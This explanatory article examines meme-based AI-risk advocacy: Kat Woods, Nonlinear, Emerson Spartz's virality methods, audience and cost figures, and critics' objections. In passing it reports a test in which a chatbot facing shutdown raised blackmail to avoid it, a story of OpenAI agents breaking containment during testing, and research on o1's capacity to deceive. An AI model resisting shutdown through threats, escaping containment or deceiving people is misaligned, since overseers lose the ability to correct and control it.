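# Meme-driven social media outreach on AI risk: Kat Woods, Nonlinear and their critics

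## Who makes AI-risk memes, and the case for them

AI-risk memes are short, easily copied pieces of online content, usually captioned pictures, that warn about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Advocates post them on social networks such as X and Reddit, often alongside brief, emotional posts, and hope that strangers will share them. Kat Woods, who co-founded the charity Nonlinear, is one of the most visible of these advocates. Her co-founder, Emerson Spartz, made a career of getting web content to spread.

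They are worried about AI existential risk, or x-risk, which is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024), Woods argued that companies are building systems that may soon be smarter than people, and that nobody knows how to control something smarter than its makers. Such a system could be dangerous without hating anyone. Humans are causing a mass extinction of other species mostly because they want the land, and Woods expects an indifferent AI to treat humans in much the same way. She also worries that dictators and terrorists would use a powerful system to cause harm on purpose. She uses the term "minimum viable x-risk" for any AI capable of killing everyone, whether or not it beats people at everything. She wants developers to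 slow down until they know how to build such systems safely, but she does not want a permanent ban. Researchers disagree sharply about how likely any of this is, and a meme has little room to explain that disagreement.

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in 1976, before internet memes existed, for a unit of culture that spreads from mind to mind. The World's *What does going viral mean* (2018) recounts that Dawkins compared memes to genes but also noticed that they could act like viruses, and it traces talk of content "going viral" to that comparison. Content goes viral when it spreads mainly because people pass it on, rather than through the first audience that sees it.

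The best-known AI-risk meme is probably the "shoggoth", a shapeless, many-eyed monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. At the end of 2022, a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew one holding up a small smiley-face mask. The monster stands for a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, which learns by predicting the next word across enormous amounts of text. The mask stands for the extra training that makes the chatbot polite. The serious point is that people can learn little from a chatbot's friendly manner about what goes on underneath, which even its developers understand poorly.

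People have redrawn the shoggoth thousands of times, and the central idea mostly survives, but it is less certain that the warning does. Elon Musk also shared the picture, not long before news reports that he was recruiting a team to build a less "woke" rival to ChatGPT, and he may well have had a different complaint in mind. Someone who thinks chatbots are too politically cautious can read the mask as censorship just as easily as others read it as false reassurance.

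### Woods, Nonlinear and Spartz

Woods came to AI from global health and charity start-ups. According to Clearer Thinking, she had founded four charities within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good. One, Charity Science Health, helped vaccinate more than 200,000 children in India. Another, Charity Entrepreneurship, has launched dozens more charities.

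Woods and Spartz founded Nonlinear in 2021. The writer Ozy Brennan says it runs many small projects, including a podcast that turns forum posts into audio, prizes for blog posts, and quick grants for charities that lost their funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. By 2024 she was also promoting the Nonlinear Network, where AI safety projects apply for money in one place and donors browse the applications.

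The memes come from Woods's own posting, not from any of that. The forum user "just browsing" named her as one of the "power users" making several subreddits more alike. That user typically agreed with the facts behind her memes but disliked how the memes presented them.

Emerson Spartz supplied most of Nonlinear's money, according to Brennan, and earned it from websites built to be shared. He started MuggleNet, a Harry Potter fan site, at 12. On his own website, he says he went on to start more than twenty large viral content sites, including the trivia site OMG Facts, and then the media company Dose. His documented role in Nonlinear is co-founder and main funder, and any claim that he designs or tests Woods's memes is a guess. His ideas are still relevant because he has explained in more detail than most people why content spreads, and the case for emotional outreach relies on the same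 mechanism.

### Spartz's theory of virality

Spartz's interest in virality grew out of an interest in influence. At 27, he recalled in a Leveling Up interview, *How A Middle School Dropout Built A 50 Million Pageview Site*, that he had read four short biographies a day as a boy and concluded that people who change the world tend to become influential first. He saw the ability to make things go viral as the closest thing to a superpower, since a person who had it might tip elections or start movements.

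He began with Facebook, where he set up dozens of pages, varied hundreds of features, and looked for the ones that went with rapid growth. After enough rounds, he said, he could tell within twenty seconds whether a page would take off. This is his own account of his success, and a correlation across pages does not show which feature caused the growth. But the procedure is easy to follow, since it consists of trying many versions, keeping what spreads, and dropping the rest.

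By the time James Warren visited Dose for Poynter (2016), a journalism institute's publication, software had taken over much of this work. Editors picked stories they thought worth sharing. The company's algorithms then produced dozens of headlines for each story at once, quickly measured which one worked best, and steered the story toward the audiences most likely to share it. Dose judged a story by whether people shared it, and when readers' behavior contradicted an editor's choice, the company followed the readers.

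Spartz told Leveling Up that there are two ways to get people to share. One is what he calls bribery, where a company offers a discount to customers who tell their friends. He thinks most businesses should do this because it is easier. The other is to provoke strong emotion. People share almost none of the articles they click on, so a post has to jolt them out of passive scrolling. He also thinks that people share things to say something about themselves, which is why they share serious magazine articles they have not read.

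Spartz told Poynter that positive stories travel much better than negative ones, except for those that provoke anger, and he listed anxiety among the feelings that do not move people to act. But Jonah Berger, who studies why people share, told Knowledge at Wharton that anxiety, like anger, boosts sharing. If Spartz is right, a post that leaves readers quietly worried about extinction from AI is much less likely to spread than a funny or infuriating one.

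Angry people want someone to blame, but Woods describes the machine as merely indifferent, so the companies building it are a more natural target. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the public is already angry at billionaire AI executives who seem to answer to nobody, and urges the safety movement to take the frustration behind memes and Instagram comments seriously.

The other half of Spartz's method is volume. He conceded to Leveling Up that nobody can reliably predict whether a particular item will go viral, but said a publisher can "hit more home runs" by taking more swings and improving the odds on each. He gave the hypothetical of a 1% chance of success per article. At that rate, a site that publishes 1,000 articles can expect ten hits. A site that publishes 100 can expect one, and has about a 37% chance of getting none if the articles succeed or fail independently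 (0.99^100). He also advised copying what has already spread rather than inventing something new. Meme makers do this by default, since a familiar picture with a new caption uses a format people already like to share.

Even so, hits faded. Spartz said three sites once took off together and raised the network's traffic from 70 million to 140 million page views a month, but the network then lost 20 to 30 million a month as the trends passed. That is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants to build lasting concern about AI.

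Warren's article for Poynter is friendly but pointed. Other people had created the stories that Spartz's company promoted, and Warren wrote that Spartz had a "very different definition of quality", favoring a feel-good tale of someone beating the odds over an exposé of a failing foster care system. Spartz did not really dispute this. He said his model could not pay for that kind of reporting, though he thought it important that somebody did. He also conceded, importantly for AI outreach, that a serious series might draw a small audience and still change things if the right people read it and acted. A meme campaign is a bet that, for AI risk, the right people include a large part of the public, or at least people who pay attention to what the public feels.

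### The argument for short, emotional posts

Woods starts from the belief that people don't take the danger of AI seriously enough, partly because it is vague. The threat, she told Clearer Thinking, is "not well-placed to trigger our instincts". When she worked on global poverty, she could show people photographs of hungry children, and they felt compassion without further argument. AI risk has no equivalent photograph, and the feared outcomes range from nuclear war to engineered disease to something nobody has thought of.

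She did not mention memes in that interview, so applying her diagnosis to the shoggoth is an inference, though a small one. The shoggoth gives a face to something that otherwise looks like an empty text box. The wider case for emotional posts also has to be pieced together, because different people have argued for different parts of it.

Woods's case for memes begins with politics. She believes that most people already want AI companies to move cautiously (she recalled polls showing well over half, though not the exact figures) and that politicians and corporations don't realize this. So she defends what people often mock as "slacktivism", such as liking a post, sharing it, or putting a pause symbol in a profile name. She compares the situation to the story of the emperor with no clothes, in which everybody can see the problem but somebody has to say so loudly enough for the rest to realize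 they are not alone. She also recommends calling and writing to elected representatives, arguing that offices notice because few constituents do it.

Noah Wilson, another advocate of public outreach, makes the historical version of this claim. He argues that the great changes in society came about when public sentiment shifted and forced institutions to respond, rather than through quiet conversations among experts. This is too sweeping, since Woods's own examples of technologies the world has slowed include biological weapons, and the 1972 treaty banning them owed more to governments and scientists than to any mass movement. The weaker claim that visible public concern makes it easier for politicians to act is much more plausible and is enough for the argument.

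Woods's case also assumes, though she does not say so in the interview, that few people will ever read a long argument about AI risk. Technical papers and forum essays reach people who were already looking for them. Andrea Miotti, who runs the British AI safety nonprofit ControlAI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that there is a "massive awareness gap with the public" and that people now get much of their information from online creators. Videos that ControlAI paid such creators to make have drawn far larger audiences than its own channel. This supports the assumption about where attention goes, but it provides little evidence about whether memes can hold that attention, since strangers share memes for free and ControlAI paid for the videos.

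If Spartz is right that people share what they feel strongly about, a post that stirs feeling will travel further than an equally accurate post that doesn't. Together, these claims imply that short, emotional posts can reach people whom papers never will, and that some of those people will make their concern visible to politicians. This argument is a reconstruction. Neither Woods nor Spartz lays out all of it in these interviews, and a fair critic could accept most of the steps while rejecting one.

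The chain also obscures the difference between two theories of what a meme is for. In Woods's emperor theory, a post doesn't have to teach anyone anything, because its likes and shares show that many people care. It fails only if the people in power never see that response. A commenter on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests how they might see it, pointing out that journalists use X too. The commenter, who has worked on informing the public about x-risk since 2021, calls online x-risk communication, including memes, "firmly net positive".

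The other theory is that memes introduce people to the subject. *Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok* argues that a clip need not link to a course or a career adviser, because the platform's algorithm will keep showing similar material to anyone who finds the first clip interesting, and the curious will eventually find the serious resources themselves. On this theory a meme succeeds only if some viewers go on to learn more, whereas on the first it could succeed just by being widely shared.

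### How sharing multiplies an audience

Small differences in how often people share a post can greatly change how many people eventually see it, as simple arithmetic with hypothetical numbers shows.

Suppose N people see a post first, and each viewer brings in R new viewers on average. The first audience brings in N × R people, who bring in N × R² more, and so on. Call the total T. Apart from the first N, each person in the total came through somebody else in the total, so T = N + R × T. Rearranging gives:

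T = N / (1 − R), provided R is below 1.

With a first audience of 1,000, a post eventually reaches 2,000 viewers if R = 0.5 and 10,000 if R = 0.9. If each share puts the post in front of 50 new people, 1% of viewers must share it for an R of 0.5, and 1.8% for an R of 0.9. Fewer than one extra sharer per hundred viewers therefore makes the final audience five times as large. That is why a publisher might test dozens of headlines to raise the share rate by a fraction of a percentage point, and why an advocate might appeal to a stronger emotion.

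The formula assumes that R stays the same in every round, which overstates the post's reach if, as is likely, an advocate's followers share more readily than strangers do. It also assumes that every viewer is new, though friends' audiences overlap, and that people see the post only through shares, though platforms also recommend posts. At R = 1 or above the sum has no limit, but in practice the post spreads only until it runs short of new people.

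The formula also counts only viewers. If a calm post reached 2,000 people and one in 200 of them called a politician, it would produce ten calls. If a more emotional version reached 10,000 people but only one in 2,000 called, it would produce five. The bigger audience helps only if the share of viewers who act falls by less than a factor of five.

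## What view and follower counts show

Applying that arithmetic to Woods's memes requires knowing how many people see them, and neither Woods nor Nonlinear seems to have published a total. Woods did tell Clearer Thinking that people who occasionally share posts about AI risk can know they are making a difference. Her Reddit posts score well, but her critic "just browsing" points out that people who dislike that sort of post may have left. The better figures available for other people who warn about AI online give some idea of how large the audience can get and how little we can learn about it from a view count.

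The X account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had about 188,000 followers in September 2026. Its name is a half-joking term for trying to stop AI from killing everyone. Followers have chosen to see more of an account, so they are a better sign of lasting interest than views, but a worse sign that the account reaches new people. The commenter on *The sorry state of AI x-risk advocacy* who praised this account also noted that some x-risk interviews, and some tweets by the longtime AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, have millions of views, and concluded "that's not a bubble anymore". That is probably right, but view counts don't show how many of the views come from the same enthusiasts, so they don't show how far the material reaches beyond the bubble.

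### The Coxon thread

The largest of these audiences was for a resignation announcement. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, wrote seven posts on X saying that he had quit the AI company Anthropic, and that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put the thread at 169 million views by September 13. That was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint.

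Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) mistakenly described the posts as "seen by 100 million people". The counter records how many times posts were displayed, not how many people saw them. If the total of 169 million views covers all seven posts, it amounts to about 24 million complete readings. The number of people would be lower still if some returned to the thread or saw it several times in a feed.

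Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, also for Fortune, doubts that Coxon's argument explains why he did so much better than Leike, since more senior people had made the same argument at least four times since 2023. He mainly credits timing. When Leike resigned, data centers were barely a political issue. By September 2026 most Americans opposed having one nearby, and governors of both parties had moved to restrict them, so a warning about AI companies reached people who were already annoyed with them. Coxon's colleagues also backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%.

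Lichtenberg's other, less flattering explanation is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. A claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, whatever the evidence for it. This can happen to true claims as easily as false ones, and it may start just because certain large accounts happened to share a post first.

Both explanations are plausible, but each was made after the fact to explain a single event. Timing also seems an incomplete explanation. When Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, opinion on data centers was just turning, but the post warning that "the world is in peril" had only about a million views after 48 hours. Perhaps the backlash needed a few more months to build, or perhaps Coxon was lucky. Either way, the thread is weak evidence about memes, because Coxon had worked at both companies and had just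 given up a job, and a meme can't reproduce that background.

### Paid videos and free clips

Paying YouTube creators gave the nonprofit ControlAI a more repeatable way to reach people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration with a YouTube creator in 2025 got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million, each roughly 200 times the channel's total.

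The two sets of figures cover overlapping periods, so they aren't a true before-and-after comparison, and the channel itself didn't take off. ControlAI paid to appear in front of audiences that others had spent years building. The 1.8 million figure mostly reflects SciShow's existing audience, since many regular viewers would have watched that day whatever the episode was about. That may still be a good use of money, because these are people who would never look up an AI safety group. SciShow's star, Hank Green, told the Inquirer that he leans toward thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us".

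A video's title also matters a lot. Drew Spartz (not Emerson Spartz of Nonlinear), who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of using blackmail to prevent it. The video did poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. If the new title was responsible, it multiplied the audience without changing what viewers would learn from the video.

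Michaël Trazzi's approach is closer to Woods's, because he posts short clips often and relies on the platforms to spread them for free. In 2025 he asked donors on Manifund, a public funding site, to pay him to cut interviews with well-known AI figures into clips for TikTok and YouTube. His posts had drawn 1.3 million views in the four weeks to August 10. Once the grant began, he reported 2.6 million views for August 10–23 and 2.4 million for August 24–September 7. His TikTok following grew from about 2,000 to 18,000 over those two periods.

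Nearly half of the first period's views went to one clip, in which the former Google CEO Eric Schmidt talked about what AI would do in the next year or two. A clip of Yudkowsky saying that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence got 68,000 views, under 3% of the total. One of Trazzi's most popular earlier clips was about whether ChatGPT logs stay private in a lawsuit. He defends such clips as a way to draw people toward the serious material. But as Nathan Metzger complained on the funding page, some of the most-watched clips barely touched on AI safety, and none of them asked viewers to do anything.

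Nearly 60 creators at a bootcamp in Berkeley in July 2026 had to post a short video every day. According to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*, most of them never went viral. The most-viewed video on the program's feed was a joke about a woman texting her ex-boyfriend. One fellow got more than 6 million views for a TikTok about AI, but it debunked false claims about how much water data centers use, so if anything it makes AI look better.

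### What a thousand views cost

Creators who ask for money often quote a cost per thousand views, as advertisers do. The figure may be based on actual or hoped-for views, so it is important to check which.

| Project | Projected cost per 1,000 views | Cost per 1,000 views, from reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's clips, August–September 2025 | $4 (best case) or about $6 (base case) | about $1.60 |
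| Singh's creator program, December 2025 | $3.90–5 | no cost reported |
| Trazzi's hunger-strike video, reported in 2026 | none | about $155 |

Trazzi asked for $2,000 a week and gave 500,000 weekly views as his best case, which works out to $4 per thousand views. He reported 5 million views over about four weeks, which lowers the cost to $1.60 per thousand, well below the $5–15 he estimated for TikTok advertisements. Some potential donors were still unimpressed. Marcus Abramovitch thought that students, or people in poorer countries, could do the same work for a quarter or a fifth of the price. Trazzi replied that finding good clips took him five or six hours a day and that people who tried to match his results within a month or two would often fail.

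The second project, *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program* (Singh, 2025), proposed paying about 100 small creators to make roughly 275 videos, and forecast 11–14 million views for $55,000. With six days left to contribute, it had raised nothing. Ten creators had already produced more than a million views, but the page didn't list the cost of those views. The forecast assumed that half of the videos would pass 50,000 views. A creator whose video got only 5,000 views would still have earned $100, or $20 per thousand views.

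The hunger-strike video, which covered a protest against Google DeepMind, cost about $13,500 and got 87,000 views, so each view cost nearly a hundred times as much as a view of one of the clips. But Trazzi thinks it may have mattered more. A couple of weeks after it came out, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he would pause AI development if everyone else did too. Trazzi had heard from friends at the company who had seen the video, and he assumes it put pressure on Hassabis or prompted a journalist to ask him about a pause. This is a guess, and Hassabis might have said the same thing without the video. If Trazzi is right, though, the video was a far better use of money than the clips, which can't be seen from the view count.

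### Adjusting for watch time and audience

Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to fix some of this by counting minutes and then weighting them:

quality-adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Where creators didn't supply their own data, the study generally assumed that people watch a third of a video. Qa, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a random person and higher for viewers with more influence, money or talent. Qf, or fidelity, covers how well a video gets its message across and how much that message matters, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, a popular explainer of AI safety. If two minutes of a video are worth one minute of Miles's to you, its Qf is 0.5. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one you most want people to hear. None of the three directly measures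 accuracy, so a clear and persuasive video with factual errors scores lower only if the scorer notices them and counts them against it.

If a nine-minute video gets 100,000 views and people watch a third of it on average, it gets 300,000 minutes of viewing. With a Qa of 2 and both other weights at 0.5, that becomes 150,000 adjusted minutes, or 150 per dollar if the video cost $1,000. The study found that good channels got about 150 to 300 per dollar. Ordinary YouTube videos of 5 to 30 minutes and channels that earned revenue did best, while short clips and long podcasts did worse.

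Trazzi disputed his score, saying that the study had understated his short-form viewing time by a factor of ten and had counted costs from weeks before his grant began. His corrections raised his result from 18 adjusted minutes per dollar to 389. Abramovitch defended counting those costs, arguing that creators could otherwise look efficient by not paying themselves for a while. His point about costs is reasonable, but a score that can change twentyfold in one exchange of comments is too unstable to rank projects whose scores are at all close.

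Nobody has scored Woods's memes by viewing time, and they would probably do badly. If a million people each looked at a picture for two seconds, the total would be about 33,000 minutes, while Trazzi's hunger-strike video collected 156,000 minutes from 87,000 views. A defender of memes could fairly reply that minutes are the wrong unit because a good meme makes its point in two seconds.

### From a million views to people who act

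Audience size, however it is measured, doesn't show how much effect the outreach had. Some views are repeats. Trazzi avoids ending TikTok clips with a request because viewers then leave instead of watching again, which hurts a clip's reach. Part of a popular clip's success therefore comes from the same people watching it twice.

Some viewers are also outside the creator's intended audience. Trazzi pitched his clips as a way to reach the young, but his data showed mostly viewers over 24 in rich countries. He had named one young writer as the kind of recruit he wanted, and she replied that she had never used TikTok. CJ the X, a mentor at the Berkeley bootcamp, suspects that such a program can only reach people who already agree with its founders, though this is an impression and not a measurement. Reaching only those people would be a serious problem if memes are supposed to introduce people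 to AI risk, but a smaller one for Woods's emperor argument, which only requires that people who already care about the issue speak up.

Nobody knows what viewers would have done without the memes, and this is the hardest gap in the evidence to close. Someone who called a senator after seeing a meme in September 2026 might have called that week anyway because of Coxon.

Here is how quickly a big number can shrink. Every rate in this example is hypothetical:

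- A post gets 1,000,000 views, and each person sees it 2.5 times on average, so it reaches 400,000 people.
- One in four of them takes it in, which leaves 100,000.
- One in 200 of those calls a politician, volunteers or donates, which leaves 500.
- Three in five of those would have done it anyway, so the post is responsible for 200.

At $4 per thousand views, the post cost $4,000, or $20 for each extra person who acted. If only one reader in 2,000 acts, the same number of views leads 20 extra people to act, at $200 each. Two hundred calls could still be a bargain, particularly if they go to a few offices that rarely hear about AI.

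One visitor to the Berkeley bootcamp urged the fellows to count what viewers do instead of views and followers. A creator's impact is the number of views multiplied by the impact of each one, but platforms report only the number of views. Creators who chase views will drift toward whatever is popular, since videos about everyday worries such as job loss or deepfakes will nearly always get more views than videos about extinction. Counting clicks on a link to a course, petition or campaign shows whether this is happening. Totalling the clicks over a month is better than judging each video, because some videos can build an audience while others ask it to do something.

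Trazzi's early figures show both the appeal and the difficulty of tracking what viewers do next. About 0.5% of viewers clicked through to his profile, and those roughly 5,000 visits produced 4,000 plays of the videos pinned there. His profile had no clickable link at that point, so he couldn't track viewers any further. Counting clicks would also miss people who were persuaded gradually without clicking, and he expects much of the benefit to come that way. Clicks can become a vanity metric too, if a creator raises the total by replacing a demanding request with an easy one.

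Woods already asks people to take actions that someone could count. She recommends calling politicians, and she directed Clearer Thinking's listeners to volunteer projects run by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. With a link used only in her memes, someone could count how many people clicked through from them, but not how many would have found PauseAI without her.

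## What critics object to, and how defenders reply

Critics can describe what a post is like for them to read, which counts of views and clicks don't measure. The most direct complaint about Woods is *Everywhere I Look, I See Kat Woods*, a LessWrong post by just_browsing, the user who accused her of making several subreddits more alike. The post concerns her memes on Reddit, not her posts on X, and just_browsing shares her worry about AI.

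just_browsing later described the post as partly venting for fun, which "landed with absolutely nobody here", and partly an earnest question about whether the memes do more good than harm. The thread is decent evidence of how a few readers reacted, and anyone can check its claims about a given meme against the meme itself. It can't answer the earnest question, because the people arguing were regulars on a forum where AI risk is a standard topic. A stranger scrolling through Reddit may react quite differently.

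### Whether the memes are any good

In a passage that another LessWrong user, seed, quoted in a reply, just_browsing wrote that the memes feel like engagement bait, meaning content made to draw clicks, replies or shares regardless of what it teaches, and that they seemed to convey feelings rather than facts. But much of the objection is that the memes aren't funny. If they were, just_browsing said, the post would have been about how awesome it is that Woods is everywhere.

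seed found them funny. There isn't much to be done with a disagreement between two people about a joke, except to notice that better jokes would apparently have satisfied the critic. So the complaint isn't really about memes as a format, or about posting a lot of them.

seed also accused the critic of "concern trolling", which means posing as a worried friend in order to attack. Someone who was genuinely curious, on this view, would have run an internet survey or asked Woods privately. The accusation seems harsh, since just_browsing went on to answer objections in some detail, but the survey was a good idea. It would be just as good an idea for Woods, and Spartz's old method of testing many versions on strangers would suit it well.

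Another commenter called the post a personal attack. It named Woods in the title and mocked her style as "cringe". It was also posted on a forum whose members were likely to share the author's tastes, and not on Reddit, where her audience could have answered. The commenter considered insulting a named person for fun a more vicious kind of engagement bait than the memes. Someone else in the thread found the tone needlessly harsh but didn't think it proved any intent to attack. This disagreement has no bearing on whether the memes work.

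### What Reddit votes prove

One defense of the memes is that Reddit users upvote them. But just_browsing pointed out that a post's score can rise when people who dislike such posts leave, because the score is roughly upvotes minus downvotes.

Suppose, for example, that 600 regular voters in a subreddit like a certain kind of meme and 400 dislike it. If they all vote, the meme scores 200. If 300 of the people who dislike it get tired of the subreddit and leave, the next such meme scores 500. The score has more than doubled, although nobody has changed their mind and the audience has shrunk by 30%.

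The critic's own claim has a similar weakness. just_browsing remembered the subreddits as more varied six months or more earlier, but knew of no way to look up what their front pages had looked like then. So we can't conclude much from either the high scores or the supposed decline. Under Woods's emperor theory, likes show other people that they aren't alone, so the votes have some value in themselves, but less if the only people left to see them already agreed.

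### Persuading people instead of informing them

When just_browsing was asked for an example of a meme meant to convince rather than educate, the critic chose one whose packaging seemed to suggest that every objection to AI x-risk is easy to debunk, so only a stupid person would remain unconvinced. But many thoughtful people, just_browsing wrote, have studied the likelihood of x-risk at length and found the question hard and full of uncertainty. In reply, seed said that many of Woods's posts debunk faulty arguments that lots of people make, and called this "just valid discourse."

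Both of them can be right, because knocking down a bad objection to a claim doesn't prove the claim. For example, a meme might mock the idea that we could simply unplug a dangerous AI. The point might be a good one, since a program can run on many machines at once and people may come to depend on it. But someone who accepted it would still know almost nothing about how likely an AI is to become dangerous. The meme does no harm if readers conclude only that one objection is weak, but it misleads them if they conclude that the whole question is settled, even if everything in it is true. Newcomers to the subject are the most likely to make that mistake, and they are the people memes are supposed to reach.

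The more general dispute is whether advocates should try to persuade people at all. LessWrong exists to help its members think more clearly, and seed described its norm as explaining instead of persuading. The rest of the world has no such norm. seed wrote that "The goal of AI safety isn't to make people smarter" but to stop anyone from deploying unsafe AI. Feelings move people to act, and people often feel better when they know that others share theirs. But seed accepted that it's wrong to manipulate people's feelings to make them believe things contrary to the facts.

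This seems right but incomplete. People don't expect an anti-smoking poster to review the medical literature. But LessWrong's norm has a practical purpose. Jokes and fear work for false claims as well as true ones, so an advocate who relies on them can be wrong for a long time without finding out. And supporters who never learned the reasons for their view may drop it if the other side's jokes are more persuasive.

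People can also be afraid without doing anything about it. just_browsing had written elsewhere about the rapid progress of AI that "I am just worrying" and that it would be more useful to get on with worthwhile projects. Woods wants worried people to call their representatives, which gives them something to do, but a meme that doesn't mention this leaves readers to think of it themselves.

### The PETA comparison

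just_browsing compared Woods's content to that of PETA, the animal rights group known for its provocative publicity. The fear is that sufficiently bad memes could make people take AI safety less seriously, as PETA's may have done for veganism. The critic also mentioned Pepsi and Wendy's commercials that had suffered a backlash, in the second case because the memes were dated. A company may benefit even from bad publicity, but just_browsing doubted that a cause would.

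According to the passage seed quoted, the work of Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, and videos of machines grinding up male chicks persuaded just_browsing to go vegan. Those videos are surely more upsetting than any meme, so the critic can't be against all appeals to emotion. But the videos are also evidence, because they show something that really happens, whereas a drawing of a monster in a mask is not. Woods herself has pointed out that AI risk has no equivalent to such footage.

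seed's reply was that PETA's goal is to protect animals, not to be popular. To show that PETA achieves it, seed copied a long list of successes from PETA's own website, trusting that they were true. According to the list, PETA persuaded more than a dozen companies, including Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson, to give up an experiment in which laboratories drop mice and other small animals into water they can't climb out of. McDonald's agreed to basic welfare improvements for farmed animals after two years of negotiations and more than 400 demonstrations. PETA's undercover investigations of pig farms led to the first felony indictments of farm workers. "It seems what PETA does works," seed concluded.

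Some of what PETA does probably works, and its list of victories is good evidence that a group can achieve a lot even when people find it embarrassing. But PETA credits those victories to negotiations, protests, lawsuits and undercover investigations, and none of them to a meme, so the list doesn't show that the embarrassing material helped. It may have, if companies gave in sooner to a group willing to make a lot of noise.

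just_browsing accepted, after a quick search, that PETA seemed to have helped get vegetarian options onto fast-food menus, but still suspected that it had turned the public against vegetarians. Both could easily be true. The trouble for AI campaigners is that the second effect may matter more to them. A restaurant chain can add a veggie burger without asking the public to like PETA. Woods wants the leading AI companies to slow down, which would cost them far more, and they probably won't do it unless governments make them. That requires a good deal of public support.

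In an earlier discussion of the "Don't make us look bad" problem, just_browsing quoted the political analyst David Shor, who said that activists gain attention and foundation money by saying controversial things in the least favorable light. Everyone else in the movement shares the damage to its reputation. This argument about incentives isn't evidence of Woods's motives, but it does suggest that an activist's own success is a poor guide to whether the movement is better off. At the time, just_browsing wasn't sure how much harm extreme voices do, and thought that having none might mean no progress.

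### Shoggoths without an explanation

Thane Ruthenis, who also believes in AI x-risk, criticized the X account AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes in *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*. Ruthenis thought that AI researchers, US officials and heavy users of X had mostly made up their minds already, and that the general public was the audience worth reaching. Ruthenis believed most of the public thought of AI as chatbots running on code that somebody had written by hand and fully understood.

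Ruthenis argued that the meme account was speaking mostly to X users, in a shrill voice full of jargon. The main example was its habit of calling AI models "shoggoths" without explaining the word. Readers who don't know the joke about the mask just see a stranger shouting about a monster. Ruthenis thought the account was better suited to creating "an echo chamber of AI-terrified fanatics" than to reaching the public.

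Summarizing a paper on public opinion, Ruthenis writes that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and best of all the first time. A failed attempt leaves them knowing a bit more and makes them harder to persuade later. Ruthenis used this as an argument against small protests, but if it is right, it would apply to memes too. One commenter called it a "Pretty strong conclusion with no evidence", and Ruthenis responded by asking for evidence that small protests help, though neither of them offered much evidence.

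The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that informs the public about existential risks, defended the meme account in a comment by saying that journalists use X too. This is a reasonable reply, because a few journalists could spread the idea to millions of people who never see the account. But they might also report that people who worry about AI are fanatics. The founder also thinks that the most effective outreach is very unlike a meme: a leading AI professor speaking on a media channel people trust, with longer items having more effect. The memes can do more good than harm, as the founder believes, and still be one of the weaker options.

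Part of the problem may be where people see the memes. plex announced that AI Safety Info, an educational website, had adopted a collection of AI-safety memes, most of them from the account that Ruthenis dislikes. plex wrote that memes "at their best" convey key points in a form that people remember and easily share. A visitor to the website who doesn't know what a shoggoth is can presumably look it up, while the same person on X will probably scroll on.

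Explaining the jargon wouldn't solve everything. Another commenter on Ruthenis's post described people whose bosses make them use AI tools that don't work and then blame them for the failures. To these people, anyone who says AI is improving fast sounds like their "delusional boss". They may well be angry at AI companies, but a meme about frighteningly capable AI could strike them as an advertisement for it.

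### Fear, hype and factual errors

The journalist Tenbarge (2026) takes that suspicion much further in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*. Writing a few days after the Coxon thread, she called apocalyptic claims a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation, and argued that they also terrorize the public. She had reposted a skeptical response to Coxon on Instagram and received many messages, some from anxious people and others from people who couldn't see why a company would want to say its industry might end humanity. She would rather talk about harms that AI already causes, such as pollution, disinformation and fake nude images.

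Tenbarge is criticizing the industry, not Woods, and the accusation of selling something doesn't fit a charity founder who wants AI companies to slow down. But people who see a meme often don't know who made it, and a warning that AI could kill everyone sounds much the same from a charity as from a company with shares to sell. Ruthenis, who disagrees with Tenbarge about extinction, shares part of her suspicion, arguing that AI companies have an interest in exaggerating how close they are to building something momentous and that people who fear x-risk are especially likely to believe them.

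The messages show that some of Tenbarge's followers were frightened. They don't show how common this was, or whether the fear was excessive, which depends on how dangerous AI is. Futrelle (2026) argued in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, that recent reports about AI's destructive power were a reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) accepted that anxiety about AI is rational but called the previous ten days of conversation "absurd and irresponsible".

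Sharp had also discussed a viral "sci-fi rendition" of a hack by OpenAI agents that broke containment during testing. Calling it "sci-fi" is a judgment about how the story was told and doesn't by itself show that any detail was wrong.

A LessWrong commenter more specifically accused a popular AI newsletter's author of misreporting research on OpenAI's o1 model. Researchers had tested whether o1 was capable of deceiving people, and the newsletter supposedly treated the result as proof that it was already deceptive. But a capability test may put a model in an artificial situation to see what it can do, so the result is weak evidence of how often the model would do the same in ordinary use. The mistake would be easy to make in a meme, because a caption has no room for that distinction. Still, this is one reader's complaint about a newsletter, not an established error in a viral meme.

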